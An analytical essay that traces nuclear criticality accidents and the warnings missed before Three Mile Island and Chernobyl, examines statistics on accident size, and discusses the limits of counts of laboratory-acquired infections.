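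Staff still commonly broke the limits on how much a vessel could hold. In 1953 they openly logged vessels above the 500-gram limit. In 1960 a production engineer changed a log to show 400 grams, the permitted amount, for a vessel that held 682. In 1968 a shift supervisor found a tank over its limit, with plutonium-rich solvent floating on top, and decided to fix the problem himself. Two operators siphoned the solvent into a glass bottle and emptied it into a 60-litre vessel meant for weak waste. By then the plant had replaced most of its unsafe equipment, but people could still carry in other unsafe vessels.

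The second bottle started a chain reaction, and people evacuated the building when the alarm sounded. The supervisor tricked the radiation officer into leaving the area, went back in alone and apparently tried to either move the vessel or pour its contents down a drain. That caused a larger burst, and he died about a month later. McLaughlin and colleagues attribute one death, which seems to be this one, to a supervisor's excessive concern with putting things right before management found out. They recommend policies and regulations that encourage people to report such problems themselves and that favour learning over punishment.

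### What one plant could learn from another

The first American process accident, at Y-12 in June 1958, was the fourth in the world. The first three happened at Mayak and killed four people, but American engineers could not read about any of them. The 1989 edition of the catalogue covered eight process accidents, all American or British. The 2000 edition was the first to include the Russian accidents, after American and Russian laboratories began to exchange information in the 1990s. Some of the details came from Russian visitors, who answered questions for hours in the evening at a Los Alamos home.

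It is hard to say how much harm this secrecy did. Accident rates in the two countries rose and fell at nearly the same time, although the Americans knew nothing of the Soviet accidents. Perhaps each country learned mainly from its own accidents, or perhaps production pressure eased in both. Both had to learn some of the same lessons separately. One concerned the organic solvents that plants use to extract uranium or plutonium from watery solutions. Stray solvent floats on the solution and can keep collecting metal from every batch that passes beneath it. This contributed to the Los Alamos death in 1958, an accident at the Siberian Chemical Combine near Tomsk in 1963, the death at Mayak in 1968 and an accident at Windscale in England in 1970.

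The Windscale accident suggests that openness would not have been enough. American accounts of the Los Alamos accident were in print by then, but an engineer could have read them all without suspecting the hazard at Windscale, which was a deep trap in the pipework. Designers regarded the trap as a safety feature because it kept contamination from flowing back, but it also held 39 litres of solvent in a vessel, perhaps for as long as two years. Windscale's batches were each too weak to become critical, but the solvent had drawn 2.15 kilograms of plutonium out of them.

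Even within the Soviet Union, similar mistakes recurred. In January 1963 a supervisor at the Siberian Chemical Combine wrote down a uranium content ten times too low. An operator telephoned the laboratory for a later result, and the staff gave him the figure for a different vessel, which happened to support the error. Almost three years later an operator at Mayak telephoned for the analysis of batch 1726 and received the figure for batch 1826. The true uranium content was about 138 times the figure he received, and he loaded seven times the permitted amount. The catalogue does not record whether anyone at Mayak had heard about the earlier accident.

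### Tokaimura, 30 September 1999

The Japanese company JCO prepared nuclear fuel at Tokaimura, north-east of Tokyo. It mostly handled uranium enriched to 5% or less for ordinary power stations, but in September 1999 it was filling a small order for the experimental reactor Joyo, with uranium enriched to 18.8%. The safety limit for that material was 2.4 kilograms per batch. The approved procedure required workers to dissolve each batch in a special vessel and store the solution in tall, narrow columns.

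Three operators dissolved the uranium in steel buckets, which saved about an hour, and poured it through a funnel into a precipitation tank 450 millimetres across. The tank had a stirrer to make the product uniform, and it was easier to drain than the narrow columns, whose tap was only ten centimetres above the floor. The operators added four batches on 29 September and two more the next morning. At about 10:35, when they had nearly finished pouring the seventh, the solution became critical.

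A dose of about 4 gray equivalent, a unit for severe radiation doses, is enough to kill half of untreated people. The man holding the funnel received an estimated 16–20 and died after 82 days. The man pouring received an estimated 6–10 and died after 210 days. The third operator, at a desk a few metres from the tank, survived.

This reaction went on for about twenty hours, whereas in many earlier accidents it had stopped by itself within minutes. It lasted partly because water in a cooling jacket around the tank was reflecting neutrons back into it. JCO had no plan for a criticality accident. Its workers gathered at the usual assembly point, found high radiation there and had to move further away. According to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999), the company took about 40 minutes to notify the national authorities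 and did not tell the fire station that the accident was nuclear. Three firefighters carried the injured men to hospital and received small doses themselves. At 3 p.m. the mayor of Tokaimura advised everyone within 350 metres to leave, without waiting for guidance from the government. At 10:30 p.m., twelve hours after the accident began, the prefecture advised the roughly 310,000 people living within ten kilometres to stay indoors.

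After midnight, JCO employees went in teams of three to open the pipes that fed the cooling jacket, which they could reach from outside the building. Each team stayed only briefly, to limit its dose. Some of the water did not drain, so they forced it out with argon gas, and the reaction stopped at 6:15 a.m.

### A danger that the licence ruled out

Twenty-one process accidents had happened before this one, and eight of them had been public for years. Yet the officials who licensed the plant had found "no possibility of criticality accident occurrence" from malfunctions and other failures. NRC (2000), the American nuclear regulator's review, reports that because of this judgement the building had no criticality alarm and the national plan for nuclear disasters did not cover it. The Japanese regulator had not inspected the plant since 1992. After a fire and explosion at another nuclear facility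 nearby in 1997, it considered inspecting JCO but decided against it because JCO had had no reportable events. This repeated the error of the ten quiet years, because JCO's clean record was some evidence about the work it had done in the approved way, but the regulator did not know that the company had changed the way it worked.

Nuke Info Tokyo's *Judgement on JCO Criticality Accident*, from a Japanese citizens' group, traces the change to a request made many years earlier by the customer, a state nuclear corporation. After the plant had passed its safety review, the corporation asked for 40-litre lots of uniform solution, and in 1986 JCO began mixing the solution in steel cans. The Nuclear Safety Commission accepts that the safety review concentrated on equipment and did not adequately describe this step. JCO later wrote its own procedure, which its manufacturing and quality divisions approved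 without asking the safety division. Company spokesmen told reporters that they had not submitted the procedure to the regulator because they knew the regulator would refuse it. JCO had also laid off about a third of its staff in the year before the accident. Two of the three operators had never run this process, and the third had only a few months' experience of it.

A very similar accident had happened 35 years earlier, in July 1964, at a new commercial plant in Wood River Junction, Rhode Island. An operator poured a bottle of concentrated uranium solution into a vessel 457 millimetres across, seven millimetres wider than JCO's tank. The vessel was meant for mixing sodium carbonate, but two operators had started washing contaminated solvent in it, with a supervisor's permission, because shaking the solvent in small bottles was tedious. The plant's licence did not cover the washing, and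 no regulator had visited in the 131 days since the plant opened. The operator received about 10,000 rad and died 49 hours later. He had mistaken the solution for solvent that contained little uranium, whereas the JCO operators knew what they were pouring but did not know that it could start a chain reaction.

Accounts of the Wood River accident had been in print for decades, so secrecy cannot explain why its lesson did not reach them. Other laboratories in Tokaimura had people who understood criticality very well, and who came to help once the JCO accident had started. But officials who believe that an accident is impossible have no reason to look for earlier examples or to make operators learn about them. The new edition of the Los Alamos catalogue was almost ready for the printer that September, and was held back so that JCO could be added.

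### After Tokaimura

Within three months of the accident, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had finished its investigation, and the government had revised the law to require periodic inspections of fuel plants and passed a new law on nuclear emergencies. The government also revoked JCO's licence and opened a criminal investigation. The commission named ignorance of the risk of criticality as the underlying cause, and urged the industry to give up what it called the "safety myth" and assess risks instead. But the investigation's chairman warned in his conclusions that making responsibilities too strict leads to cover-ups, of which the falsified log at Mayak may be an example. He also admitted that nobody could easily say which part of the system would have needed changing to prevent the accident.

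The NRC in the United States reviewed the seven causes that Japan had identified and concluded for each that its own oversight needed no change. Some confidence was justified, because American plants had to have criticality alarms and were inspected regularly. But much of the review compared American requirements with Japanese failures, and JCO's approved procedure had also been adequate on paper. In a statement after the accident, the NRC said that no commercial American fuel plant had had a criticality event in 35 years. That period begins just after the Wood River accident, and the count leaves out the 1978 accident at a government plant in Idaho.

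Process plants reported no criticality accidents between Tokaimura in 1999 and October 2020, according to *Nuclear Criticality Accidents in the Workplace* (2020), a paper by the Education Committee of the American Nuclear Society's Nuclear Criticality Safety Division. The committee credits written standards, sturdier designs, better hazard analysis and the sharing of lessons. With no reported accidents in 21 years, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.14 a year, provided that the scale and kind of work stay the same. An earlier gap of more than 18 years between reported process accidents ended at Novosibirsk in 1997, and Tokaimura followed 28 months later.

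### Small accidents and large ones

As in the Los Alamos experiments, the size of a burst had little to do with who died. The largest of the 22 accidents, at Idaho in October 1959, split about 4 × 10¹⁹ atoms, some 40,000 times as many as the smallest, at Windscale. An operator there turned on a compressed-air line too hard, starting a siphon that carried 200 litres of uranium solution into a large waste tank. The reaction boiled away nearly half of the tank's liquid. Thick shielding protected the staff, and the highest dose, 50 rem, came from airborne radioactive material as people left the building. The accident that killed the Mayak operator in 1957 was about 400 times smaller. The burst near Tomsk in 1978 was 13,000 times smaller than Idaho's, but a worker lost both hands and forearms because he was putting a fourth plutonium ingot into a container by hand when it became critical.

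The NCSD Education Committee notes that everyone who died was within about a metre of the material, and that people up to about five metres away received serious but survivable doses.

None of the 22 accidents did serious harm beyond the site. Only Tokaimura gave members of the public a measurable dose. The mayor had advised roughly 200 residents to leave. About 90% of them received less than 5 millisieverts, around two years of natural background radiation, and none received more than 25, well below the yearly limit for nuclear workers. The accidents did not damage the equipment either. Y-12 was running again within three days, and in January 1963 the Siberian Chemical Combine restarted its process within twelve hours.

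The industry could therefore survive repeated accidents and learn from them. Soviet plants had nine accidents in nine years before the rate fell, and after each one investigators and managers still had a working plant where they could apply what they had learned. The decline after 1965 is good evidence that people can bring a hazard under control this way when each accident harms only people nearby. It is much weaker evidence about a hazard that could do irreversible damage the second or third time it occurs, because process plants were still having fatal accidents after their first sixteen accidents.

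## Power reactors: the events before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The accidents in process plants did little harm outside the site. A power reactor holds far more radioactive material, along with enough heat to drive it into the open air, so a bad accident can harm people far away. Two of the worst happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 and at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. Before each accident, there had been smaller events with some of the same failures, and engineers had described the danger in writing.

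### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The valve was on top of the pressurizer, the tank that keeps a reactor's cooling water under pressure. As water and steam escaped, the pressure fell, but the water level in the pressurizer rose because steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water up into it. The operators took the high level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were adding more. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they stopped the leak by closing a backup valve on the same pipe. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

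Eighteen months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, in a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, that had been running at nearly full power. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. More than 100 alarms sounded in the early stages. The operators saw the water level in the pressurizer rising and cut the flow from the emergency pumps from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted over two hours, water no longer covered much of the core, and the metal tubes around roughly 90% of the fuel rods failed.

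The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open. A short instruction about the pumps could have prevented the accident, and people at Babcock & Wilcox had been asking for one. In November 1977 Joseph Kelly, an engineer there, proposed telling customers when it was safe to turn the pumps down. In February 1978 a more senior colleague, Bert Dunn, wrote that if the Davis-Besse event had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered.

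A reasonable technical question held up the memos. Operators learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely with water, because without a cushion of steam a surge in pressure could damage the pipes. Staff in the department that wrote to customers worried that the new instruction would cause the pressurizer to fill. In August 1978 they asked another department to settle the matter, but the company had still sent nothing to its customers when the accident happened. It had neither accepted nor rejected Dunn's advice, and nobody had made sure that it reached a decision.

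An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, analysed the combination of rising water level and falling pressure, and his work went to the manufacturer and the NRC. Neither passed the warning on to the plants. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the company had not told its customers about those failures either.

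These documents are strong evidence because they predate the disaster, but they would have been harder to pick out in 1978 than they are now. Nine stuck valves had led to no meltdown, and the regulator was concentrating on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Even without noticing Davis-Besse, though, the regulator had a warning from a 1974 government risk study, which found that small leaks were much more likely than large ones and could end the same way. The President's Commission concluded from the study's figures that, after more than 400 reactor-years of operation in the United States, people should have expected an accident like Three Mile Island.

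The public and the industry both survived the accident at Three Mile Island. About 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while 7.5 million stayed in the reactor's cooling system. The commission estimated the cost at $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the reactor, and more if they could not. The accident was also a warning, and a much more prominent one than Davis-Besse. In response, American plants changed their training and emergency instructions. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the Soviet Union did not act on the lessons, which included training operators better and reviewing operating experience systematically.

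### Leningrad, Ignalina and Chernobyl

Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design in which graphite slows the neutrons and water carries off the heat. The water also absorbs some neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer, so more boiling can speed up the chain reaction, and a faster reaction causes more boiling. The strength of this effect depends on the fuel and on how many control rods, which absorb neutrons, are in the core.

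The rods also had a flaw. Most had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, with 1.25 metres of water beneath the graphite when the rod was fully raised. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced this water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core could speed up for several seconds. With nearly all the rods fully raised, an emergency shutdown could therefore increase the power at first.

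The first serious warning came on 30 November 1975, when a fuel channel ruptured at Leningrad unit 1, the first RBMK power reactor, and radioactive material escaped. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in the channel. But the ministry responsible for the reactor's design set up a commission, which in May 1976 considered how steam affected the reaction. The Kurchatov Institute, which oversaw the science behind the design, argued that the reactor needed an additional, faster shutdown system, and the commission recommended more calculations and experiments.

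A later Soviet inquiry, chaired by N. A. Shteynberg, took this as proof that the commission's members had understood the design was at fault. Its 1991 report, which the IAEA reprinted, found that nobody had told the people in charge of running RBMK plants the real causes of the Leningrad accident.

One rule that did reach the plants required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core, and to shut the reactor down if they could not. According to an operator's account in Nuclear Engineering International, the limit dates from the Leningrad accident, and staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought it was meant to help them control how power was spread through the core. Because they did not know that the emergency shutdown might make things worse with too few rods in place, they could easily treat the rule as a matter of convenience. The plant's computer took 10 to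 15 minutes to calculate the equivalent number of rods, on equipment about 50 metres from the control desk, and no alarm sounded when the number fell too low.

The second warning was more specific. In late 1983, physicists starting up the Ignalina plant in Lithuania found by experiment that inserting the control rods could briefly speed up the reaction. The same effect appeared around the same time during the start-up of Chernobyl unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. The Kurchatov Institute described how the effect might become dangerous after an ordinary reduction in reactor power, and added, "It seems likely that a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations."

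The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and announced a limit on how many rods operators could fully raise. But nobody imposed the limit or changed the rods, and according to the IAEA "apparently the matter was forgotten". Many people seem to have thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. The proposed limit was also badly chosen. Shteynberg's inquiry pointed out that a crew could have obeyed it with the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core, far below the existing minimum of 15.

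On the night of 26 April 1986, the crew of Chernobyl's unit 4 were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps for a short time as it slowed down. The reactor's power fell almost to zero during the preparations, and the crew could raise it only to 200 megawatts, well below the planned 700. Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel after a drop in power, so they had to raise nearly all the control rods to keep the reaction going. According to a later calculation, the equivalent of eight rods remained in the core. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Three seconds later the instruments registered a dangerous rise in power, which would destroy the reactor. Six seconds after that, they showed pressure building up around the core, a sign that a fuel channel had ruptured.

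Nobody knows for certain what started the surge. The IAEA thinks that boiling in the core contributed and that the descending rods were probably decisive. It also faults the crew, especially for changing the test as they went while the reactor was in a state they had not planned for. Shteynberg's inquiry was more forgiving, noting that an automatic cut from full power could have brought a reactor into a similar state in about an hour without anyone intervening, and that shutting it down might then have set off the same disaster. If that is right, better discipline at Chernobyl would have prevented the crew from causing the accident this way, but the same accident could still have happened after an automatic power cut.

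The Leningrad accident gave more than ten years' warning of Chernobyl, and the experiments of 1983 gave almost two and a half. Within six weeks of the Chernobyl disaster, the authorities had announced the main remedies, including extra absorbers in the core, a minimum of 30 rods instead of 15, and stops that kept the rods from rising all the way. They later added a shutdown system that worked in 2.5 seconds instead of 18. Shteynberg's inquiry found that engineers had known about all the defects in the shutdown system and had proposed clear remedies before the accident, one of them as early as February 1977. Los Alamos had also made changes quickly after a death, installing narrow pipes after its fatal accident in 1958.

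Even then, the Soviet authorities were slow to share what they knew. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, their experts blamed the operators and did not mention the flaw in the rods. The IAEA's advisers found this account plausible. Some analysts elsewhere could not reproduce the surge from the data, so they looked for another cause and suggested the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987, about four years after their colleagues had measured it.

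### Putting a number on a near miss

Dunn had to judge for himself how close Davis-Besse had come to a meltdown. Since 1979 the NRC has routinely made such estimates through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its analysts use a model of the plant that lists the combinations of failures that could damage the core. They treat the failures that happened in the real event as certain, give everything else its usual chance of failing, and add up the chances of all these combinations. The programme counts an event as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

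Invented numbers can illustrate the calculation for an event like the one at Davis-Besse in 1977. The valve has stuck and the operators have cut back the pumps, so both count as certain. If 20% of crews would fail to find the leak in time, and a quarter of those would also fail to turn the pumps back up, the chance of core damage is 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%. The result depends heavily on whether the analyst uses the reactor's actual 9% power or, like Dunn, asks what would have happened at full power.

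In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure. NRC analysts estimated that the risk of the lining bursting, together with faults in the emergency cooling system, had added about 6 in 1,000 to the chance of core damage over one year. No event in the following twenty years added as much as 1 in 1,000.

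Scores like these help a manager who receives 1,000 accident reports and cannot tell which matter. If each event has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a meltdown, the expected number of meltdowns is 0.01. One more event with a 6 in 1,000 chance would raise that number to 0.016, so it deserves most of the attention.

However, the scores are only as accurate as the model used to calculate them. The RBMK's designers had calculated that if the core lost its water, the reaction would speed up at first and then shut itself down. Calculations from 1980 onwards showed that it would keep speeding up, and adequate three-dimensional models became available only shortly before the Chernobyl accident. A precursor programme that relied on the original calculations could have given the Leningrad accident a reassuringly low score.

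### How large the largest accidents are

Another approach is to count actual accidents instead of relying on models. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) lists 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014 that each killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. It measures harm in 2013 dollars, including evacuation, clean-up and lost production, and adds $6 million for each death. The yearly rate of accidents costing more than $20 million, per operating reactor, fell from the 1970s and dropped markedly after Chernobyl. It then stayed roughly level, at 0.002 to 0.003 by 2014, or about one such accident a year worldwide.

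The cost of accidents also changed around the time of Three Mile Island. Among accidents above $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the most expensive accidents became more extreme. Wheatley and colleagues describe the later accidents with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident costs more than *x* is (*u*/*x*)^α, where *u* is the smallest cost counted. They estimate α at about 0.55. An accident that exceeds any given cost then has a 28% chance of exceeding ten times that cost, since 10^(−0.55) is about 0.28. When α is below 1, the distribution has no finite average, and one accident can account for a large share of all the damage on record. The March 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems, made up nearly 60% of the total cost of all 174 accidents.

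Wheatley and colleagues argue that the largest accidents are bigger than even this distribution would predict from the smaller ones. They call these outliers "dragon-kings" and associate them with accidents that escalate uncontrollably once they pass a certain point. If they are right, small accidents are a poor guide to how bad the worst will be, because something different happens in the worst ones. They also ask whether better safety measures may have suppressed small accidents while making extreme ones more frequent or larger.

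The evidence that runaway accidents form a separate class is weaker than the evidence for a heavy tail. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), which applies outlier tests to the nuclear data, acknowledges that the shape of the data weakens the tests when they cover the 20 largest events. It cites the presence of outliers in both cost and radiation released as support for its result. But the two measures cover largely the same few accidents, so the second adds less evidence than a new set of accidents would. Only 33 of the 174 events had a radiation score.

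The evidence for a fall in frequency also has weaknesses. The researchers searched for accidents in English, so they were likely to miss ones that the Soviet Union kept secret. They included accidents at mines and fuel factories but divided the total by the number of power reactors. An earlier study, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), counted 0.55 incidents a year before Three Mile Island, 3.6 between then and Chernobyl, and slightly more than two afterwards. The rise after 1979 partly reflects the growing number of reactors, but Wheatley and colleagues think it plausible that the industry also began reporting more small events, which would lower the median cost even if accidents had not become milder.

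A more basic objection is that each accident changes how reactors are designed and run. Three Mile Island led to full-scale control-room simulators and new emergency instructions, and Fukushima prompted designers to look for ways to cool a reactor for long periods without mains power. An industry that keeps fixing its faults may not have a stable accident rate to measure. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find lasting patterns in losses even though their customers learn from accidents. That is a fair defence of their estimate for ordinary accidents, which rests on dozens of cases, but it gives less support to their forecast of a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, because so few accidents have come near that size.

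If Fukushima accounts for 60% of the total damage, the other 173 accidents together cost about two-thirds as much as Fukushima did. All the earlier accidents in the dataset combined therefore cost less than Fukushima alone. This concentration of damage in one accident does not depend on the outlier tests or the forecast.

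## What the counts of laboratory infections show and miss

Nuclear regulators know how many power reactors exist and how long each has run, so researchers can estimate how often reactors have accidents. Nobody has such figures for microbiology laboratories. Microbiologists have recorded thousands of infections among their colleagues over more than a century, but each count covers different events, and none includes a good measure of how much work the laboratories were doing.

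The historical baseline is a survey of about 5,000 American laboratories that S. E. Sulkin and R. M. Pike published in 1951. They found 1,342 infections, 39 of them fatal. A few years later, Reitman and Wedum pointed out in *Microbiological Safety* that a recognisable accident explained only 215 of these infections, or 16%. Pike kept collecting cases and had 3,921 by 1976. According to the National Academies' *Descriptive Epidemiology of Occupational Infections of Laboratory Workers*, about 4% of reported cases were fatal, and the most common diseases in Pike's collection were brucellosis, Q fever, typhoid, viral hepatitis and tuberculosis.

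Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) made the broadest count for 2000 to 2021, in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*. They searched the medical literature and several public databases for reports in English, Chinese and German, and excluded people who were exposed to a pathogen but not infected. They found 16 escapes and 309 infected people, eight of whom died. The infections were described in 94 reports and involved 51 pathogens.

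One *Salmonella* outbreak accounts for much of that total. It infected 109 people across 38 American states, mostly students and staff of teaching and clinical laboratories. Without it, the worldwide count would be 200 infections in almost 22 years, or about nine a year.

Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, looked for events that bear on the risk of a global catastrophe, and included only pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. Their 71 events fall broadly into deliberate use, accidents in weapons programmes and accidents in research, which are the most numerous. In some, nobody fell ill, as when a laboratory lost track of infected mice. Manheim and Lewis drew on news stories, books, government reports and documents released under freedom-of-information law, without a systematic search, and they call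 the result a lower bound. They also applied their rules unevenly. They say they excluded the frequent laboratory infections with the bacterium *Brucella*, but they list about ten *Brucella* events.

Their list does include near misses, which a count of infections leaves out. In 2004 and 2005 a private company sent test kits to thousands of laboratories around the world to check how well they could identify influenza. The kits were supposed to contain a harmless strain but instead contained the virus of the 1957 pandemic, to which most people under about 50 presumably had no immunity. Nobody caught it, so the event is not among Blacksell and colleagues' 309 infections, although it may have come closer to causing a pandemic than any of them.

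### What laboratories have to report

Canada has one of the few national systems devoted to laboratory exposures, meaning incidents that could infect or poison somebody. Since the end of 2015, more than 1,000 licensed facilities have had to report every exposure to all but the least dangerous class of pathogens. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed incidents that year, which affected 132 people and led to one confirmed infection and two suspected ones. From 2016 to 2024 the system recorded 507 incidents and 14 confirmed infections.

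Canadian figures give some idea of how much the published record misses. Blacksell and colleagues found three Canadian infections in almost 22 years, while the country's compulsory reporting system confirmed ten in its first six years, about twelve times the yearly rate. El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022), in *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, searched the literature for case reports that described risk factors and found nine, none of them Canadian. The compulsory count is also incomplete, because laboratories need not report infections from unprocessed samples such as a patient's blood, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Voluntary Incident Reporting*.

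In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants, including anthrax and Ebola. In 2024 it received 273 reports of releases, which can be as small as a spill outside a safety cabinet. Workers were exposed in 231 of them. Laboratories gave 945 people check-ups, antibiotics or other care, and nobody fell ill. Only 69 of the 945 worked at the 230 institutions registered to handle these pathogens and toxins. The other 876 worked at places such as hospital and diagnostic laboratories, where staff may open a sample on an ordinary bench and learn only later what was in it. Workers at Y-12 made a similar mistake in 1958, when they drained a pipe without knowing it held uranium.

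| Count | Period | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulkin and Pike | published 1951 | infections in a survey of American laboratories | 1,342 infections, 39 deaths |
| Manheim and Lewis | 1975–2016 | known events with high-risk pathogens, including deliberate use | 71 events |
| Blacksell and colleagues | 2000–2021 | infections in public reports worldwide | 309 infections, 8 deaths |
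| Tran and colleagues | 2016–2024 | exposures that Canadian laboratories must report | 507 incidents, 14 confirmed infections |
| Federal Select Agent Program | 2024 | releases of the most dangerous agents in the United States | 273 reports, no illness |

### Why no count gives a rate

An infection rate is the number of infections divided by the amount of work. Neither number is known.

Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, and the reported cases significantly understate the problem, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* (2023). Fear of blame may keep workers from reporting accidents, and fear of losing funding may deter laboratories. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* adds that laboratories face no penalties for failing to report accidents. An infection may also go unreported because neither the patient nor the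 doctor connects it with the laboratory.

An anonymous survey in Belgium gives the clearest measure of how many laboratory infections go unpublished. According to Manheim and Lewis, it covered 2007 to 2012 and found between 74 and 95 infections in addition to three that were already public. If all of these infections occurred in that period, only about one in 26 to 33 had been made public. Between 19 and 26 of the unpublished infections involved more dangerous pathogens, such as those that cause tuberculosis and rabies.

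Manheim and Lewis also cite weaker evidence, that a 2019 review of papers in PubMed, the main index of medical journals, contained only three of their 71 events. But that review covered only American workplaces from 2006 to 2015. By Manheim and Lewis's own descriptions, about 17 of the 71 events were human infections in the United States in those years, so the fair comparison is three out of 17, which still means the review missed most of them.

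Two careful counts of laboratory infections can differ widely on the same disease. Blacksell and colleagues list no laboratory infections with Q fever, a bacterial disease that people catch mainly from livestock. Manheim and Lewis list nine infected Americans between 2006 and 2015, mostly from official reports to Congress. The difference is partly because four of the nine had no recorded illness and were found through blood tests, and Blacksell and colleagues excluded routine blood testing of staff. That exclusion doesn't explain why they missed the other five, which were the kind of infection they were looking for.

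The amount of work is even harder to establish. In the late 1980s the National Academies estimated that as many as 500,000 Americans might handle infectious material at work, and thought this was probably a significant underestimate. The Canadian system divides incidents by licences, which gives 67.5 incidents per 1,000 licences in 2024. But the number of licences is a poor measure of how many people work under them or for how long. The rate was 262 per 1,000 for public health laboratories and 11.5 for private companies. The companies' lower rate could mean that they are more careful, do less of the risky work, or report less.

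Trends in laboratory infections are hard to interpret without a measure of how much hazardous work laboratories did. *Improved Biosafety and Biosecurity Measures and/or Strategies to Tackle Laboratory-Acquired Infections* describes a gradual fall in the yearly number of infections since 1965. Better methods probably contributed, but laboratories also handled fewer dangerous samples. The United States had more than 6,000 cases of brucellosis in 1947 and 407 in 1963. With fewer infected patients and animals, technicians had fewer chances to catch the disease, regardless of their methods.

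Official counts, by contrast, have risen. The US agriculture and health departments' *Report to Congress on Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents* (2007) records only 83 reports of all three kinds in almost four years. SEJ's *First Ever Biosafety Report Details 199 Mishaps With Toxic Agents* gives 199 potential exposures for 2015 alone, and the Federal Select Agent Program received 215 reports of releases in 2023 and 273 in 2024. A thirteenfold rise in accidents is much less likely than a rise in reporting. Tran and colleagues likewise think that greater familiarity with the reporting process may explain part of Canada's recent increase. A regulator who treated a rising count as proof of worsening safety would penalize laboratories for reporting honestly.

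### How often an exposure infects, kills or spreads

Proportions are easier to estimate than rates because they do not require knowing how much work the laboratories did, but they still depend on how the cases were found.

In Canada, El Jaouhari and colleagues counted 668 exposed people between 2016 and 2021, of whom nine, or 1.3%, developed a confirmed infection. Manheim and Lewis put the share of possible releases in the United States that led to infection at about 1%. The National Academies describe 13 unpublished investigations of tuberculosis in laboratories, in which 72 of 275 exposed people, or 26%, had become infected. Tuberculosis spreads through the air, which accounts for some of the difference. But those investigations began because somebody was already infected, whereas Canadian laboratories report an exposure before anyone knows whether it will cause an infection. Counting only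 exposures that come to light through an infection makes exposure seem far more dangerous than it does when every exposure is counted.

Blacksell and colleagues count 309 infected people, of whom 2.6% died, compared with about 4% in Pike's collection. The lower rate may reflect only a different mix of diseases rather than progress. *Salmonella* Typhimurium, the strain behind the large American outbreak, infected 154 of the 309 and killed one. Among the other 155 people, seven died, or 4.5%. Three of the seven people with meningococcal infections died, as did both people with plague. Even this small death count is uncertain, because both plague deaths were in the United States, but Manheim and Lewis, whose list runs to 2016, record only one plague death there.

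The true share of infections that kill is probably much lower, because a death is harder to keep quiet than a non-fatal infection. If every death became public but only one in 30 of the other infections did, roughly as in Belgium, the eight deaths would be among about 9,000 infections, a death rate of just under 0.1%.

None of Canada's nine infections spread to anyone else, which is reassuring, but nine infections are too few to rule out frequent spread. If each infection has the same independent chance *p* of spreading, the chance that none of the nine does is (1 − *p*)⁹, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.28. The Canadian record is therefore compatible with more than a quarter of infections spreading. Six of the nine were *Salmonella* or *E. coli* infections, which are weak evidence of how often a respiratory virus would spread.

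Blacksell and colleagues count 16 escapes, including four in which the pathogen got out of its safety cabinet or other inner barrier but stayed inside the laboratory. Three of the other 12 led to more than one human case: poliovirus in India, with eight or ten cases; SARS in Beijing in 2004, with 11; and *Brucella* from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, in 2019, with 10,528. Expired disinfectant reportedly caused the Lanzhou escape, which did most of the recorded harm, as Fukushima did among nuclear accidents. It led to 34 times as many cases as the 309 laboratory infections in the review, although brucellosis rarely passes from person to person.

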